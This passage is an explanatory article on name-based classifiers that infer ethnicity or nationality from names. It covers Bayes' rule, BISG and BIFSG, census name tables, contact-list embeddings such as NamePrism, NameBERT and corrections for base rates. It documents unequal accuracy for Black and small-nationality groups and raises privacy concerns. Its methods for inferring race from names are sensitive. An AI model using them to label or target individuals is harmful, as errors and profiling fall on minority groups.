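# Demographic bias in name-based classifiers: base rates, contact lists and unequal accuracy across ethnic groups

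## How a classifier infers ethnicity from a name

A name-based classifier is a program that estimates a person's race, ethnicity, nationality or gender from their name, sometimes with the help of an address. Organisations use one when they have a list of people but no record of which groups they belong to. The estimates are usually most accurate for the largest group and least accurate for small groups, or for groups whose names are also common among outsiders. In *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, Lockhart and colleagues (2023) compared the output of four gender tools and four race and ethnicity tools with the answers 19,924 scholars gave about themselves, and found substantial inequalities in whom the tools misclassified.

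A classifier takes a surname, a first name or both, and in some methods the place where the person lives, and returns a probability for each group on a fixed list. In the United States that list usually follows the census: Hispanic, White, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and multiracial. Hispanic people of any race are counted only as Hispanic. Each figure is a posterior probability, the probability that the person belongs to the group given the name and any other input. Someone with the surname Garcia will get a high probability of being Hispanic because 91% of people with that surname chose Hispanic in the 2020 Census, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026).

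Many users then assign each person a single label, usually the group with the highest probability. Some accept a label only when that probability is above a threshold such as 80%. Others add up the probabilities without assigning labels, so two people who each have a 50% chance of being Black count as one Black person in the total.

### Who uses the estimates

Lending is the best-known case. US law generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about race, except for home mortgages, so regulators can't directly check whether a car lender charges Black borrowers more. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that supervises consumer lenders, instead estimated race and ethnicity from surnames and addresses, as its *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*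 (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) traces a series of car-lending cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013 and drew heavy criticism from people who doubted that such estimates could carry legal consequences. In April 2026 the agency finalised a rule that ends its use of disparate-impact analysis, the statistical search for unintended discrimination, under the main credit law, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). Insurance regulators have moved the other way, with Colorado's draft testing rules and a New York circular letter both contemplating the use of inferred race.

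Health researchers also lack data on ethnicity, because insurers and hospitals may ask about race but often fail to get an answer. *Heuristic Algorithms for Assigning Hispanic Ethnicity* cites one large health maintenance organisation that obtained the information for only a third of its enrollees after four years of effort. Political scientists estimate turnout by race from voter lists, most of which do not record race. *Misclassification and bias in predictions of individual ethnicity from administrative records* (Argyle and Barber, 2024) also lists election forecasting and state and federal lawsuits as uses. Campaigns and advertisers can run the same software on their contact lists to reach a particular community, and social scientists run it on the names of authors, job applicants and legislators to study who gets cited, hired or elected.

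### The main kinds of classifier

The oldest method is to look up the surname in a table, such as the one the Census Bureau publishes, which gives the ethnic breakdown of people with each common surname. Earlier practice was cruder, as when the Federal Reserve used the Bureau's list of Spanish surnames to identify Hispanic borrowers in its reviews of car loans.

A later kind of tool learns from individual records that give a person's name and group. These records usually come from voter files, because a few states, including Florida and North Carolina, record the race that voters report when they register. Tools such as ethnicolr, rethnicity and pyethnicity read a name as a sequence of letters and learn which sequences go with which group, so they return an answer even for a surname that no table lists. According to Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) in *Who Gets Counted?*, the training data for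 these tools come from between one and all fifty states.

Other researchers use name embeddings, which represent names as lists of numbers so that similar names are close together. A model that has placed one surname ending in "dez" near other Hispanic surnames can make a reasonable guess about the ethnicity of another name with that ending.

Large language models can classify names without a name table or special training. The user gives the model a name and a fixed set of groups and asks it to choose one. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) uses the voter-file race categories in the United States, religious sects in Lebanon, and caste and ethnic groups elsewhere.

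All four depend on a reference population, the people whose names and groups the classifier learned from. The target population is the people it is applied to. A mismatch between the two causes many of the problems discussed in later sections.

### Bayes' rule for a name

Bayes' rule is the piece of probability theory that turns "how common is this name in each group?" into "how likely is each group, given this name?" Write r for the group and s for the surname. Then:

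P(r | s) = P(s | r) × P(r) ÷ P(s)

P(s | r) is the share of group r that has the surname. P(r), the base rate or prior, is the share of the population that belongs to group r. P(s) is the share of the population that has the surname, which equals P(s | r) × P(r) summed over all groups.

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 8,000 belong to group A and 2,000 to group B. A certain surname belongs to 1% of group A and 2% of group B, which is 80 people in group A and 40 in group B. The probability that someone with the surname belongs to group B is therefore 40 ÷ 120, or one in three. Although the name is twice as common in group B, most people who have it belong to group A.

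A census table makes this calculation unnecessary because it lists each group's share of the people with a given name. According to the 2000 Census, 73.35% of Americans named Smith were White and 22.22% were Black. These shares are posterior probabilities for the whole country, so they already reflect each group's national base rate.

### Adding the address and the first name

Smith is a weak clue to a person's group, and an address can strengthen it. Elliott, Morrison and colleagues (2009), in *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity*, joined the two in a method now known as Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, and checked it on 1.9 million members of a national health plan. With g for the place where the person lives, the formula is:

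P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ D

P(g | r) is the share of group r that lives in place g. D is the sum of the same product over all groups, which makes the probabilities sum to one.

The CFPB's white paper works the formula through for a person named Smith in California. Only the state enters, to keep the example simple.

| Group | Surname alone | Share of the group living in California | Product | BISG probability |
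|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.0043 | 5.37% |
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 0.0580 | 72.00% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 0.0134 | 16.61% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.0013 | 1.65% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.0007 | 0.83% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.0029 | 3.54% |

The products add up to about 0.081. Dividing the Black product by that total gives a probability of 16.6%, down from 22.2%, because California has about 12% of the country's people but only 6% of its Black people. The Hispanic probability more than triples but remains small. White remains by far the most probable group.

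A state is far too coarse to use in practice. The CFPB's analysts first clean the surname, removing titles such as "Jr" and splitting compound names (for Smith-Jones they try Smith, then Jones). They then convert the address to map coordinates and take the adult population of the surrounding census block group, a unit of a few streets. If the address is too vague for that, they use the five-digit ZIP code.

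The formula has a second form, which Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, use:

P(r | s, g) = [P(r | s) × P(r | g) ÷ P(r)] ÷ D

Here P(r | g) is the group's share of the neighbourhood's population, and D is again the sum of the bracketed term over all groups. The two forms give the same answer. The second divides by the base rate once because the surname table and the neighbourhood table both include it, so multiplying them counts it twice.

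Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, or BIFSG, which Voicu introduced in 2018, multiplies in one more term for the first name f:

P(r | s, f, g) = P(r | s) × P(f | r) × P(g | r) ÷ D

Suppose that the Californian Smith has a first name four times as common among Black people as among White people (an invented figure). The surname and state alone made Smith about 4.3 times as likely to be White as Black. The first name lowers that ratio to about 1.1. *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023) predicts that adding first names will help most with Black Americans, who often share surnames with White Americans but have more distinctive first names.

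Both methods assume that surname and location are independent within each ethnic group, and BIFSG also assumes that surname and first name are. Among Black people, for example, someone named Jones must be no more likely than anyone else to live in a particular place. This assumption lets the formula multiply separate tables together, but it is often false. Relatives who share a surname tend to live near one another. Dasanaike and Imai point to the Asian category, which groups Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Vietnamese people together although they have different surnames and often live in different places. A Vietnamese surname in a mostly Vietnamese neighbourhood is stronger evidence that someone is Asian than the formula allows for, because the formula counts only how many Asian people live there, not how many are Vietnamese.

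### The 2020 Census name files

In April 2026 the Census Bureau released the name tables from the 2020 Census, which most new BISG work in the United States uses. Dasanaike and Imai count 156,620 surnames and 53,616 first names, each reported by at least 100 people. The Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* gives 156,621 and 53,615. The surname file covers 298.9 million people, or 90.2% of the population, and the first-name file covers 302.0 million, or 91.1%. People with rarer names are missing from the files, and a standard BISG program estimates their group from their address alone.

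The first-name file is the main novelty, because the Bureau had published no first names since the 1990 Census. Anyone who wanted to use BIFSG had to find a table elsewhere. *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018) provided one of 4,250 first names from mortgage applications, and other researchers compiled much longer lists from the voter files of six Southern states. The new file is more than twelve times as long as the mortgage list and covers nearly the whole country instead of only mortgage applicants.

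BIFSG still depends on the independence assumption because the Census Bureau publishes first names and surnames in separate tables, without combinations of the two. The tables therefore don't show how often a given first name occurs with the surname Lee among Asian people or among Black people.

The surname files also come out years after each census. The list from the 2000 Census was published in 2007, and the 2010 list in December 2016. CFPB examiners were still using the 2000 list in March 2017, according to the notes to the agency's *proxy methodology* code. Immigration changes the ethnic make-up of the people who share a surname faster than that, and the fastest-growing surnames between 2010 and 2020 were almost all predominantly Asian.

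### Scoring a classifier

To check a classifier, a researcher runs it on people whose groups are already known and counts how many people in each group get each label. These counts form a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true group and one column for each label. The matrix below uses invented counts for 1,000 people.

| True group | Labelled White | Labelled Black | Labelled Hispanic | Total |
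|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 665 | 25 | 10 | 700 |
| Black | 104 | 90 | 6 | 200 |
| Hispanic | 15 | 5 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 784 | 120 | 96 | 1,000 |

The right-hand column gives the base rates: 70% White, 20% Black and 10% Hispanic. The diagonal holds the 835 correct labels, so overall accuracy is 83.5%.

Recall, calculated along a row, is the share of a group's members who received that group's label. Here it is 95% for White people (665 of 700), 80% for Hispanic people and 45% for Black people (90 of 200). Precision, calculated down a column, is the share of people given a label who belong to that group. It is 75% for the Black label (90 of 120), 83% for the Hispanic label and 85% for the White label. A person whom this classifier labels Black is therefore probably Black, but the classifier misses more than half of the Black people on the list, which its overall accuracy of 83.5% doesn't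 show.

The table also assumes that everyone received a label, but real tools do not always assign one. A surname may be missing from the dictionary, or a language model may refuse to guess. Coverage is the share of people who get a usable label. Pipal and colleagues report it beside accuracy because accuracy alone overstates the performance of a tool that labels only the easy cases.

Calibration concerns the probabilities themselves. A classifier is well calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a 70% probability of belonging to a group, about 70% do belong. The CFPB published the figures needed to check this for 190,435 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, where applicants' race was on record. These are the applicants whose BISG probability for the group in question fell between 50% and 60%:

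| Group | Applicants in the band | Members expected from the probabilities | Members reported | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3,346 | 1,847 | 2,196 | 66% |
| Black | 1,680 | 922 | 736 | 44% |
| Hispanic | 597 | 328 | 279 | 47% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 361 | 199 | 168 | 47% |

If the probabilities were well calibrated, every figure in the last column would be near 55%. They were too low for White applicants and too high for everyone else. The CFPB suggests this is probably because mortgage applicants are a Whiter population than the one the census tables describe.

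A well-calibrated classifier may still not be useful. One that gave every person in the invented table a 20% probability of being Black would be perfectly calibrated for that group but could not tell any two people apart.

### Which group counts as the true one

Each of these scores requires a "true" group for comparison, usually the one people report for themselves in voter files, census returns or surveys. *Heuristic Algorithms for Assigning Hispanic Ethnicity* describes self-reported ethnicity as the measure researchers generally consider best.

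Researchers can also judge a classifier against the perceived group, the one an observer would assign. Pipal and colleagues use both self-reported and perceived groups. They have the race reported by each of 19,998 North Carolina voters. For 300 political science authors, they use the judgement of a research assistant who looked at public profiles without seeing any tool's predictions. The two can disagree, for instance when a person with one Korean and one White parent has an English surname and reports being Asian.

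Whether to use perceived or self-reported ethnicity depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know whether employers discard applications from people they take to be Black needs perceived ethnicity, because employers react to the name on the page. Someone counting how many Black people applied needs self-reported ethnicity. A classifier's accuracy on one measure may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the other, and a name is only indirect evidence of how a person identifies.

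## What a classifier learns from contact lists

Some names tend to appear together in email contact lists, and a classifier can learn from that pattern even if nobody in the lists has stated an ethnicity. NamePrism, a free web tool that sorts names into 39 nationality groups or the six US census groups, works this way. Ye, Han and colleagues built it from 57 million contact lists held by a large email provider (*Nationality Classification Using Name Embeddings*, 2017). Over 100 social scientists and economists use classifiers of this kind to study discrimination and social ties, according to *The Secret Lives of Names?* (Ye, 2019).

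### Turning address books into numbers

The technique comes from software that reads large amounts of text and gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar surroundings. An address book has no sentences, so the developers made some. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Name-based Classification Of Electronic Account Users*, a patent application from Yahoo, describe the steps:

1. Score each contact by how often and how recently the account holder wrote to them.
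2. Sort the contacts by score and keep the top 20.
3. Write out the account holder's name followed by the contacts' names, in order. This is the "sentence".
4. Split every name into parts and mark each part's position, so that James as a first name and James as a surname count as different words.
5. Drop any part that occurs fewer than five times in the whole collection.

About 4.1 million name parts remained. The software then gave each one a name embedding of 100 numbers, which started out meaningless and changed a little with every pair of names found close together in a list. For a name n and a neighbour m, training tries to increase this quantity:

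log σ(v_n · v_m) + Σ log σ(−v_n · v_i)

v_n is the embedding of n, and v_n · v_m is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, which is large when the two embeddings point the same way. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The second term sums over several names i drawn at random from the whole collection (ten in Ye's later Twitter work). The first term pulls the embeddings of names from the same list together, and the second pushes the embedding of n away from those of names that have no particular connection with it.

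This version is called skip-gram. Ye and colleagues also tried CBOW (continuous bag of words), which predicts a name from the names around it and generally did better.

### Why a small group leaves a weaker trace

Contact lists can reveal ethnicity because of homophily, the tendency of people to associate with people like themselves. *ePluribus* (2010) also found that US Facebook users tend to connect along ethnic lines, so the pattern isn't limited to email.

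Equally strong homophily produces a weaker signal for a small group than for a large one. Suppose that 75% of all possible contacts belong to group A and 5% to group B, and that everyone is ten times as likely to write to a given member of their own group as to a given outsider. An account holder from group A will have a list that is about 97% group A (750 ÷ 775). Someone from group B will have a list that is about 34% group B (50 ÷ 145), so roughly 13 of the 20 names on it belong to outsiders. The random names in the formula partly compensate, because common names are drawn often and training pushes n away from them, but they can't add contacts that are missing from the list.

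### From embeddings to a label

An embedding has no group attached to it, so NamePrism also needed labelled names. Ye and colleagues collected 68 million from email users and 6 million from Twitter, each with a country. They left out the United States, Canada and Australia, where immigration makes country a poor guide to a name's origin, and sorted the remaining 118 countries into 39 groups. For a first name f, a surname s and a nationality group N, the classifier uses Bayes' rule:

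P(N | f, s) ∝ P(f | N) × P(s | N) × P(N)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Using the first name as well as the surname distinguishes Qiang Lee from John Lee, since Lee is a common surname in both China and the United Kingdom. One version of the tool replaces the base rate P(N) in the data with the group's share of the world population.

About 1.02 million name parts occurred often enough among the labelled names for a direct count. For a rarer part, the classifier averages the nationality figures of the labelled names closest to it in the embedding, which extends coverage to 4.09 million parts. If neither half of a name has an embedding, the classifier uses shared beginnings and endings of three to five letters, and finally the script, so a name written in Korean letters is classified as Korean.

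The version for US ethnicity takes each surname's ethnic shares from the 2000 Census. For each first name, Ye and colleagues averaged the shares of the surnames that went with it in US email data. This averaging weakens the evidence that first names could provide. For example, a first name might have five bearers, all Black, with the surnames Williams, Johnson, Jones, Brown and Jackson. The shares for these surnames in *Demographic Aspects of Surnames from Census 2000*, by Word, Coleman and colleagues, average 41% Black and 54% White. Black people were 11.8% of the population, so 41% is still evidence that a bearer is Black, but it is far weaker than it should be for a name that only Black people have.

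### The nearest-neighbour test

To find out whether the embeddings had captured ethnicity, Ye and colleagues took surnames from the 2000 Census list and gave each one the label of its dominant group. They then looked up the closest surname in the embedding and checked whether it had the same label. These are the results for the CBOW variant that put first names and surnames in one shared space:

| Group | Labelled surnames | Share whose nearest neighbour has the same label |
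|---|---|---|
| White | 115,000 | 0.936 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 6,000 | 0.763 |
| Hispanic | 7,000 | 0.754 |
| Black | 5,000 | 0.594 |

Each score is the recall of a classifier that copies the label of the nearest surname. Every surname counts once, however many people have it. On a map of the embedding, White, Hispanic and Asian surnames formed large connected regions, and Asian surnames split into a Chinese and Vietnamese region and an Indian one. Black surnames were scattered, which Ye and colleagues attribute to many Black Americans having had White surnames since slavery.

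They describe the differences between their four variants as relatively small. That is true for White surnames, which score between 0.922 and 0.946, but scores for Black surnames range from 0.345 to 0.594. The choice of variant therefore hardly affects the largest group's score but changes the smallest group's by about a quarter of the full scale.

Ye and colleagues attribute the low Black score to the difficulty of finding a Black neighbour, since a random name from the contact lists has a 0.74 probability of being White and a 0.03 probability of being Black. The figures partly support this explanation. The Black score is about 20 times its chance level (0.594 ÷ 0.03), while the White score is only about 1.3 times its chance level (0.936 ÷ 0.74). A classifier that ignored names and labelled everyone White would have a White recall of 100% and a Black recall of zero.

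But Asian and Hispanic surnames are nearly as rare as Black ones in this test, and they score about 0.16 higher. Rarity can explain why the three smaller groups score lower than the White one, but not much of the gap between 5,000 Black surnames at 0.594 and 6,000 Asian surnames at 0.763.

Ye's later paper allows a cleaner comparison because it repeats the test for the email embeddings on a stated set of 70,793 surnames. In the table below, the chance level is each group's share of those surnames. The last column is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, so 0% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect.

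| Group | Chance level | Email score | Score ÷ chance | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.825 | 0.96 | 1.2 | 77% |
| Black | 0.036 | 0.47 | 13.2 | 45% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.064 | 0.83 | 13.0 | 82% |
| Hispanic | 0.076 | 0.87 | 11.5 | 86% |

White surnames have the highest raw score and Black surnames the lowest. Dividing each score by chance puts Black surnames narrowly first and White surnames a distant last. However, the maximum possible ratio depends on the group's size. A perfect score would be only 1.2 times chance for White surnames, compared with 28 times for Black surnames. The ratio therefore favors small groups and is a bad way to rank groups.

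It is useful for showing whether the embedding holds any information about a group. For Black surnames it clearly does, as the embedding could not have scored 13 times the chance level by luck. The raw score matters to anyone who will use the labels, because a Black surname matched to the wrong neighbour is an error however hard the task was. The last column is the fairest of the three for comparing groups of different sizes, and Black surnames still score far below the others on it.

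### What the 3% counts

The 0.74 for White and 0.03 for Black probably describe a list of surnames, not the people in the address books, though Ye and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at the figures. The White figure is about 25 times the Black one. The ratio is 23 to 1 among the labelled surnames, but it was about 6 to 1 in the US population of 2000 (69.8% against 11.8%). Ye's 2019 paper gives the same explanation for the low Black scores and refers to labels, of which Black names make up 3.5%.

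A count of surnames is a poor substitute for a count of people, partly because the labelling rule assigns each surname to its largest group. Williams was 48.5% White and 46.7% Black in 2000, so it is labelled White, and some 716,000 Black people named Williams are left out of the Black class. Only nine of the 1,000 most common surnames had a Black majority, and Jackson, at 53.0%, was the only one in the top 50. By Word and colleagues' figures, about 7.5 million Black people, nearly a quarter of all Black people counted, had one of the other 49 surnames, each of which the test treats as White or Hispanic.

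The rule can also create errors that are not the result of a flaw in the embedding. Jackson counts as Black, while Robinson, at 44.1% Black, counts as White. If Jackson's nearest neighbour were Robinson, the test would record an error, although the two surnames have a similar ethnic make-up and probably appear in similar address books. This seldom happens with Asian and Hispanic surnames, since many of them belong almost entirely to one group. The 0.594 therefore reflects both a real weakness of the embedding and an artefact of the labels. Comparing the full ethnic shares of neighbouring surnames would separate the two, but outsiders can't do this with the original data because the email embeddings are corporate property.

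### Small nationalities

The nationality version of NamePrism has a different problem, which is that some countries supplied very few names. Ye and colleagues report its performance as an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two. A classifier with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18. NamePrism's average over the 39 groups is 0.806, but the individual scores vary enormously:

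| Nationality group | Names in the data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2,901,000 | 0.928 |
| Vietnam | 502,000 | 0.913 |
| South Korea | 68,000 | 0.861 |
| Myanmar | 7,000 | 0.607 |
| Malaysia | 242,000 | 0.480 |
| Pakistan | 101,000 | 0.449 |
| South African | 66,000 | 0.370 |
| Central Asian | 3,000 | 0.196 |
| Cambodia | 1,000 | 0.162 |
| Maghreb | 47,000 | 0.148 |

The average weights each group by its number of names, and the five largest groups (English and Celtic, Spanish, Chinese, Portuguese and French) hold about 55% of the names. Giving all 39 groups equal weight lowers the average to about 0.63.

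Ye and colleagues attribute the low scores for Central Asia and the Maghreb to countries with few Internet users, which provide few labels and few contact lists. This explanation fits Cambodia and Central Asia but fits the Maghreb less well, because Myanmar has about a seventh as many names and an F1 four times as high. South Korea and the South African group have almost the same number of names, but South Korea scores 0.861 and the South African group 0.370. Having little data clearly lowers accuracy, but a group with distinctive names can be classified well with much less of it.

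### Twitter instead of email

Because outsiders couldn't use the email embeddings, Ye built public ones using 286 million tweets from early 2018, the full follower lists of 922,140 ordinary Twitter users, and the lists of accounts those users followed. Ye trained nine sets of embeddings on different kinds of connection, such as retweets, mentions and followers, and ran the same nearest-neighbour test on each.

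The comparison gives some direct support to the idea that the embeddings work because of homophily. Embeddings made from a user's followers, who tend to be friends and family, averaged 0.72 over the four groups. Embeddings made from the accounts a user follows, nearly half of which belong to celebrities, averaged 0.68. That average rose to 0.72 after Ye removed every account with more than 10,000 followers.

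Black surnames scored lowest in all nine sets, from 0.20 for retweets to 0.33 for the best combination of sources. The email embeddings, built from a collection about twice as large, scored 0.47. The gap was much smaller for Asian and Hispanic surnames, which scored 0.79 and 0.86 with the best combination and 0.83 and 0.87 with email. Nationality scores were similar to those from email, and the Maghreb score was still 0.14.

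### Academic names and invented ones

The newest approach does not use personal contacts. In *NameBERT*, Ming, Shi and Hu (2026) trained a language model on 1.34 million names of academic authors from 99 countries, taking each author's country from the end of their affiliation ("University of Oxford, UK"). Hu also worked on NamePrism. People may work outside their country of nationality, so the researchers had GPT-4o judge whether each name in a sample was plausible for its assigned country. It accepted about 95% for East Asian countries but only about 60% for African ones. Either the African labels contain more mistakes or GPT-4o is worse at judging African names, and both would disadvantage African countries.

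Ming and colleagues also retested NamePrism on its own 39 groups. Macro-F1 averages the groups' F1 scores, counting every group equally.

| Test names | Classifier | Weighted F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic authors | NamePrism | 0.603 | 0.383 |
| Academic authors | NameBERT | 0.785 | 0.604 |
| Wikipedia | NamePrism | 0.647 | 0.113 |
| Wikipedia | NameBERT | 0.792 | 0.503 |

The academic test favours NameBERT, which was trained on names from the same source. But its lead on the smaller groups is even wider on the Wikipedia names, which were new to both models. NameBERT still performs poorly on small countries when it has to choose among all 99. In that task, its weighted F1 on the academic names was 0.676, but its macro-F1 was only 0.349. Ten of the countries, including Bhutan and North Korea, had fewer than 50 names each.

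Ming and colleagues tried to fill such gaps with invented names, which have so far been a weak substitute for real ones. They asked GPT-5 for up to 5,000 realistic names for each of 57 countries with little data, then retrained the model. Accuracy for the small countries rose from 48.2% to 50.5% on real names screened for plausibility. It rose from 28.2% to 77.3% on a test set that also contained names invented by GPT-5, but that gain mostly reflects how well the model recognises the kind of name GPT-5 invents. On the Wikipedia names, accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points for small countries but fell from 55.2% to 54.4% over all countries.

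### People who never signed up

A contact list contains other people's names, so someone who never opened an account with the provider could end up in the training data because a friend had one. The friend's consent, if there was any, couldn't cover them. Ye and colleagues say the lists yielded four times as many name parts as the labelled accounts because the lists include users of many email companies.

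The researchers did not know who the account holders were, removed email addresses from the labelled data, and kept only counts of first names, surnames and countries for the classifier. These precautions make it harder to identify a person in the training data, but they don't protect people outside it, since anyone with the finished classifier can type in a stranger's name and get an estimate of their ethnicity.

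Yahoo's patent application describes a commercial use for name-based classifiers. Its first claim ends with automatically sending targeted messages to accounts that the classifier has sorted, and the text mentions advertisements, social media posts and news. The method averages the embeddings of the names of a person's contacts and adds the result to the embedding of the person's own name, so two people called Lee could receive different advertisements because their contacts differ.

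This version had no Black class. The inventors labelled their training names automatically, using countries whose popular surnames belong overwhelmingly to one US census group, such as the United Kingdom, India and Mexico. Their table lists about 576,000 White, 479,000 Asian or Pacific Islander and 170,000 Hispanic names, and everyone else would fall under "Others". The F1 scores were about 0.98 for White and Hispanic names and 0.97 for Asian ones, but the task left out the group with the lowest score in NamePrism's own test.

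## How the base rate changes a prediction

A classifier's probability for a name is right only for a population with the same mix of groups as the one it learned from. Jonathan Chang and colleagues at Facebook faced this problem in *ePluribus* when they considered applying the census surname table to their users. If a population has a higher proportion of White people than the census population, a larger share of its Smiths will be White than the table gives. The same problem affects any classifier trained on one population and used on another with a different mix, but simple arithmetic can often correct for it.

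### Correcting a probability for a new population

Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, give the standard correction. Write n for the name and r for the group, "old" for the reference population and "new" for the target population:

P_new(r | n) = [P_old(r | n) × P_new(r) ÷ P_old(r)] ÷ D

D is the sum of the bracketed term over all groups. Dividing the posterior probability by the old base rate removes that rate's effect, multiplying by the new base rate applies the correct one, and dividing by D makes the probabilities sum to one again. BISG's second form is the same formula, with each neighbourhood treated as a new population.

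Suppose that half the people with a certain name are Black and half are White in a country that is 13% Black and 61% White. The name then turns up on a contact list that is 3% Black and 74% White. (These are Ye and colleagues' figures, which probably count surnames and not people, but they serve for an example.)

- Black: 0.50 × 0.03 ÷ 0.13 = 0.115
- White: 0.50 × 0.74 ÷ 0.61 = 0.607

The two add up to 0.722, so we divide 0.115 by 0.722. Someone on this list with the name has a 16% chance of being Black, down from 50%.

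A more intuitive calculation gives the same answer. If people with the name are evenly split between Black and White in a country with 4.7 White people for every Black person, the name must be 4.7 times as common among Black people as among White people. The contact list has nearly 25 White people for every Black person, so White people with the name outnumber Black people with it by about five to one on the list.

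The table applies the same calculation to other populations. The voter shares are 2020 survey figures from Greengard and Gelman's *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023). The last row is the North Carolina sample, in which Pipal and colleagues deliberately included equal numbers of Black and White voters.

| Population | Black | White | Probability that a bearer is Black |
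|---|---|---|---|
| Contact list | 3% | 74% | 16% |
| Reference population | 13% | 61% | 50% |
| Florida voters | 14.1% | 63.6% | 51% |
| North Carolina voters | 22.7% | 66.2% | 62% |
| Balanced sample | 28% | 28% | 82% |

Predictions change less for more distinctive surnames. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity* (2017), more than 98% of people named Xiong are Asian and more than 87% of those named Washington are Black. If everyone else with these surnames were White, a person named Xiong would still have an 87% chance of being Asian on a list where the Asian share had dropped from 6% to 1%, while the chance that a person named Washington is Black would fall from 87% to 56% on the contact list above.

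### The surname Lee in Florida

Lee is an English surname as well as a Chinese and Korean one, so the ethnicity it suggests depends heavily on where it appears. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) uses the name to show what goes wrong when a classifier has no base rate.

One method for groups and countries that lack a census name table starts from a list of typical surnames for each group, which a language model can write. A second model then learns to predict from a name's embedding whether the name belongs on a list, and outputs a "list score" for each group. The Asian list contains Lee, so Lee and names with similar embeddings get a high Asian score, even though most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black.

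The correction formula gives the same result. HowManyOfMe's *How Common Is the Last Name Lee?* reproduces the 2020 Census breakdown of the surname. The calculation below adjusts that breakdown from the national population to Florida's voters, leaving out the two smallest census categories, which together include about 5% of people named Lee.

| Group | People named Lee, US | US population | Florida voters | Voters named Lee, Florida (calculated) |
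|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 33.2% | 57.8% | 63.6% | 47% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 43.9% | 6.1% | 2.8% | 26% |
| Black | 15.3% | 12.1% | 14.1% | 23% |
| Hispanic | 2.5% | 18.7% | 19.0% | 3% |

Nationally, a person named Lee is most likely to be Asian. Among Florida voters, a Lee is most likely to be White, and White and Black people together make up about 70% of Lees. The prediction changes almost entirely because the Asian share of Florida's voters is less than half the national share.

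The whole Asian list has the same problem. It contains the surnames of 39% of Florida's Asian registered voters, but only 17% of the registrants with a surname on the list are Asian. If 2.8% of registrants are Asian, then only about 5% of everyone else has a listed surname. A listed surname is therefore good evidence, because it is about seven times as common among Asian registrants as among others, but there are 35 times as many others.

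Chasalow and colleagues fix this by using the make-up of each neighbourhood. They sort names with similar list scores into clusters and measure how common each cluster is in different places. Suppose that a cluster accounts for 5% of the names in a neighbourhood that is 10% Asian and 21% of the names in one that is 50% Asian. If the rates within each group are the same in both neighbourhoods, 41% of Asian people and 1% of other people must have a name in the cluster. The researchers then use Bayes' rule to combine these rates with the Asian share of a person's own neighbourhood. In Florida the resulting probabilities nearly matched standard BISG for White and Hispanic voters, but BISG did better for Black and Asian voters, whose lists were less precise.

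### NamePrism and the world's population

NamePrism shows what can happen when developers change the base rates without a matching test population. Its labelled names came from Internet users, so its base rates favoured countries where many people were online. The data held about ten times as many British names as South African ones, although the two countries have similar populations.

Ye and colleagues therefore built a version that uses each group's share of the world population. They assumed that a country's Internet users are a random sample of its people, so that a name is as common among South African Internet users as among South Africans in general. With that assumption, only the base rate P(N) has to change.

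They compared the two versions on 13 broad groups, using one test set from email and Twitter and another from Wikipedia. The scores are F1, and the last row weights each group by its number of test names.

| Group | Email and Twitter: Internet shares | Email and Twitter: world shares | Wikipedia: Internet shares | Wikipedia: world shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 0.636 | 0.659 | 0.314 | 0.259 |
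| Muslim | 0.612 | 0.533 | 0.615 | 0.611 |
| British | 0.648 | 0.689 | 0.794 | 0.768 |
| Japanese | 0.928 | 0.939 | 0.547 | 0.695 |
| East Asian (other than Japanese) | 0.834 | 0.811 | 0.621 | 0.549 |
| Weighted average, 13 groups | 0.790 | 0.795 | 0.648 | 0.651 |

The average score barely changed. On the email and Twitter names, scores rose for seven groups, fell for five and stayed the same for one. The score for African names rose by 0.023 on that set but fell by 0.055 on Wikipedia. For Muslim names, it fell by 0.079 on the email and Twitter set and hardly at all on Wikipedia.

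These results are weak evidence about whether world shares are the right base rates for the world, because neither test set is a sample of the world's population. The email and Twitter names come from Internet users, and Ye and colleagues also oversampled some small nationalities to have enough names to test. In the Wikipedia set, about 30% of the names are British. A base rate helps only when it matches the people being classified, and neither version's base rates matched the people in these test sets. Someone classifying the customers of a South African shop should use an estimate of who shops there rather than Internet or world shares.

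### Estimating a base rate from unlabelled names

Often nobody knows the make-up of the target population, which may be what a researcher wants to find out. The researcher can still estimate it from the names. A list with unusually many Garcias and Hernandezes probably has unusually many Hispanic people.

Chang and colleagues did this for Facebook, which did not ask its users for their ethnicity. They imagined that a population comes about in the following way:

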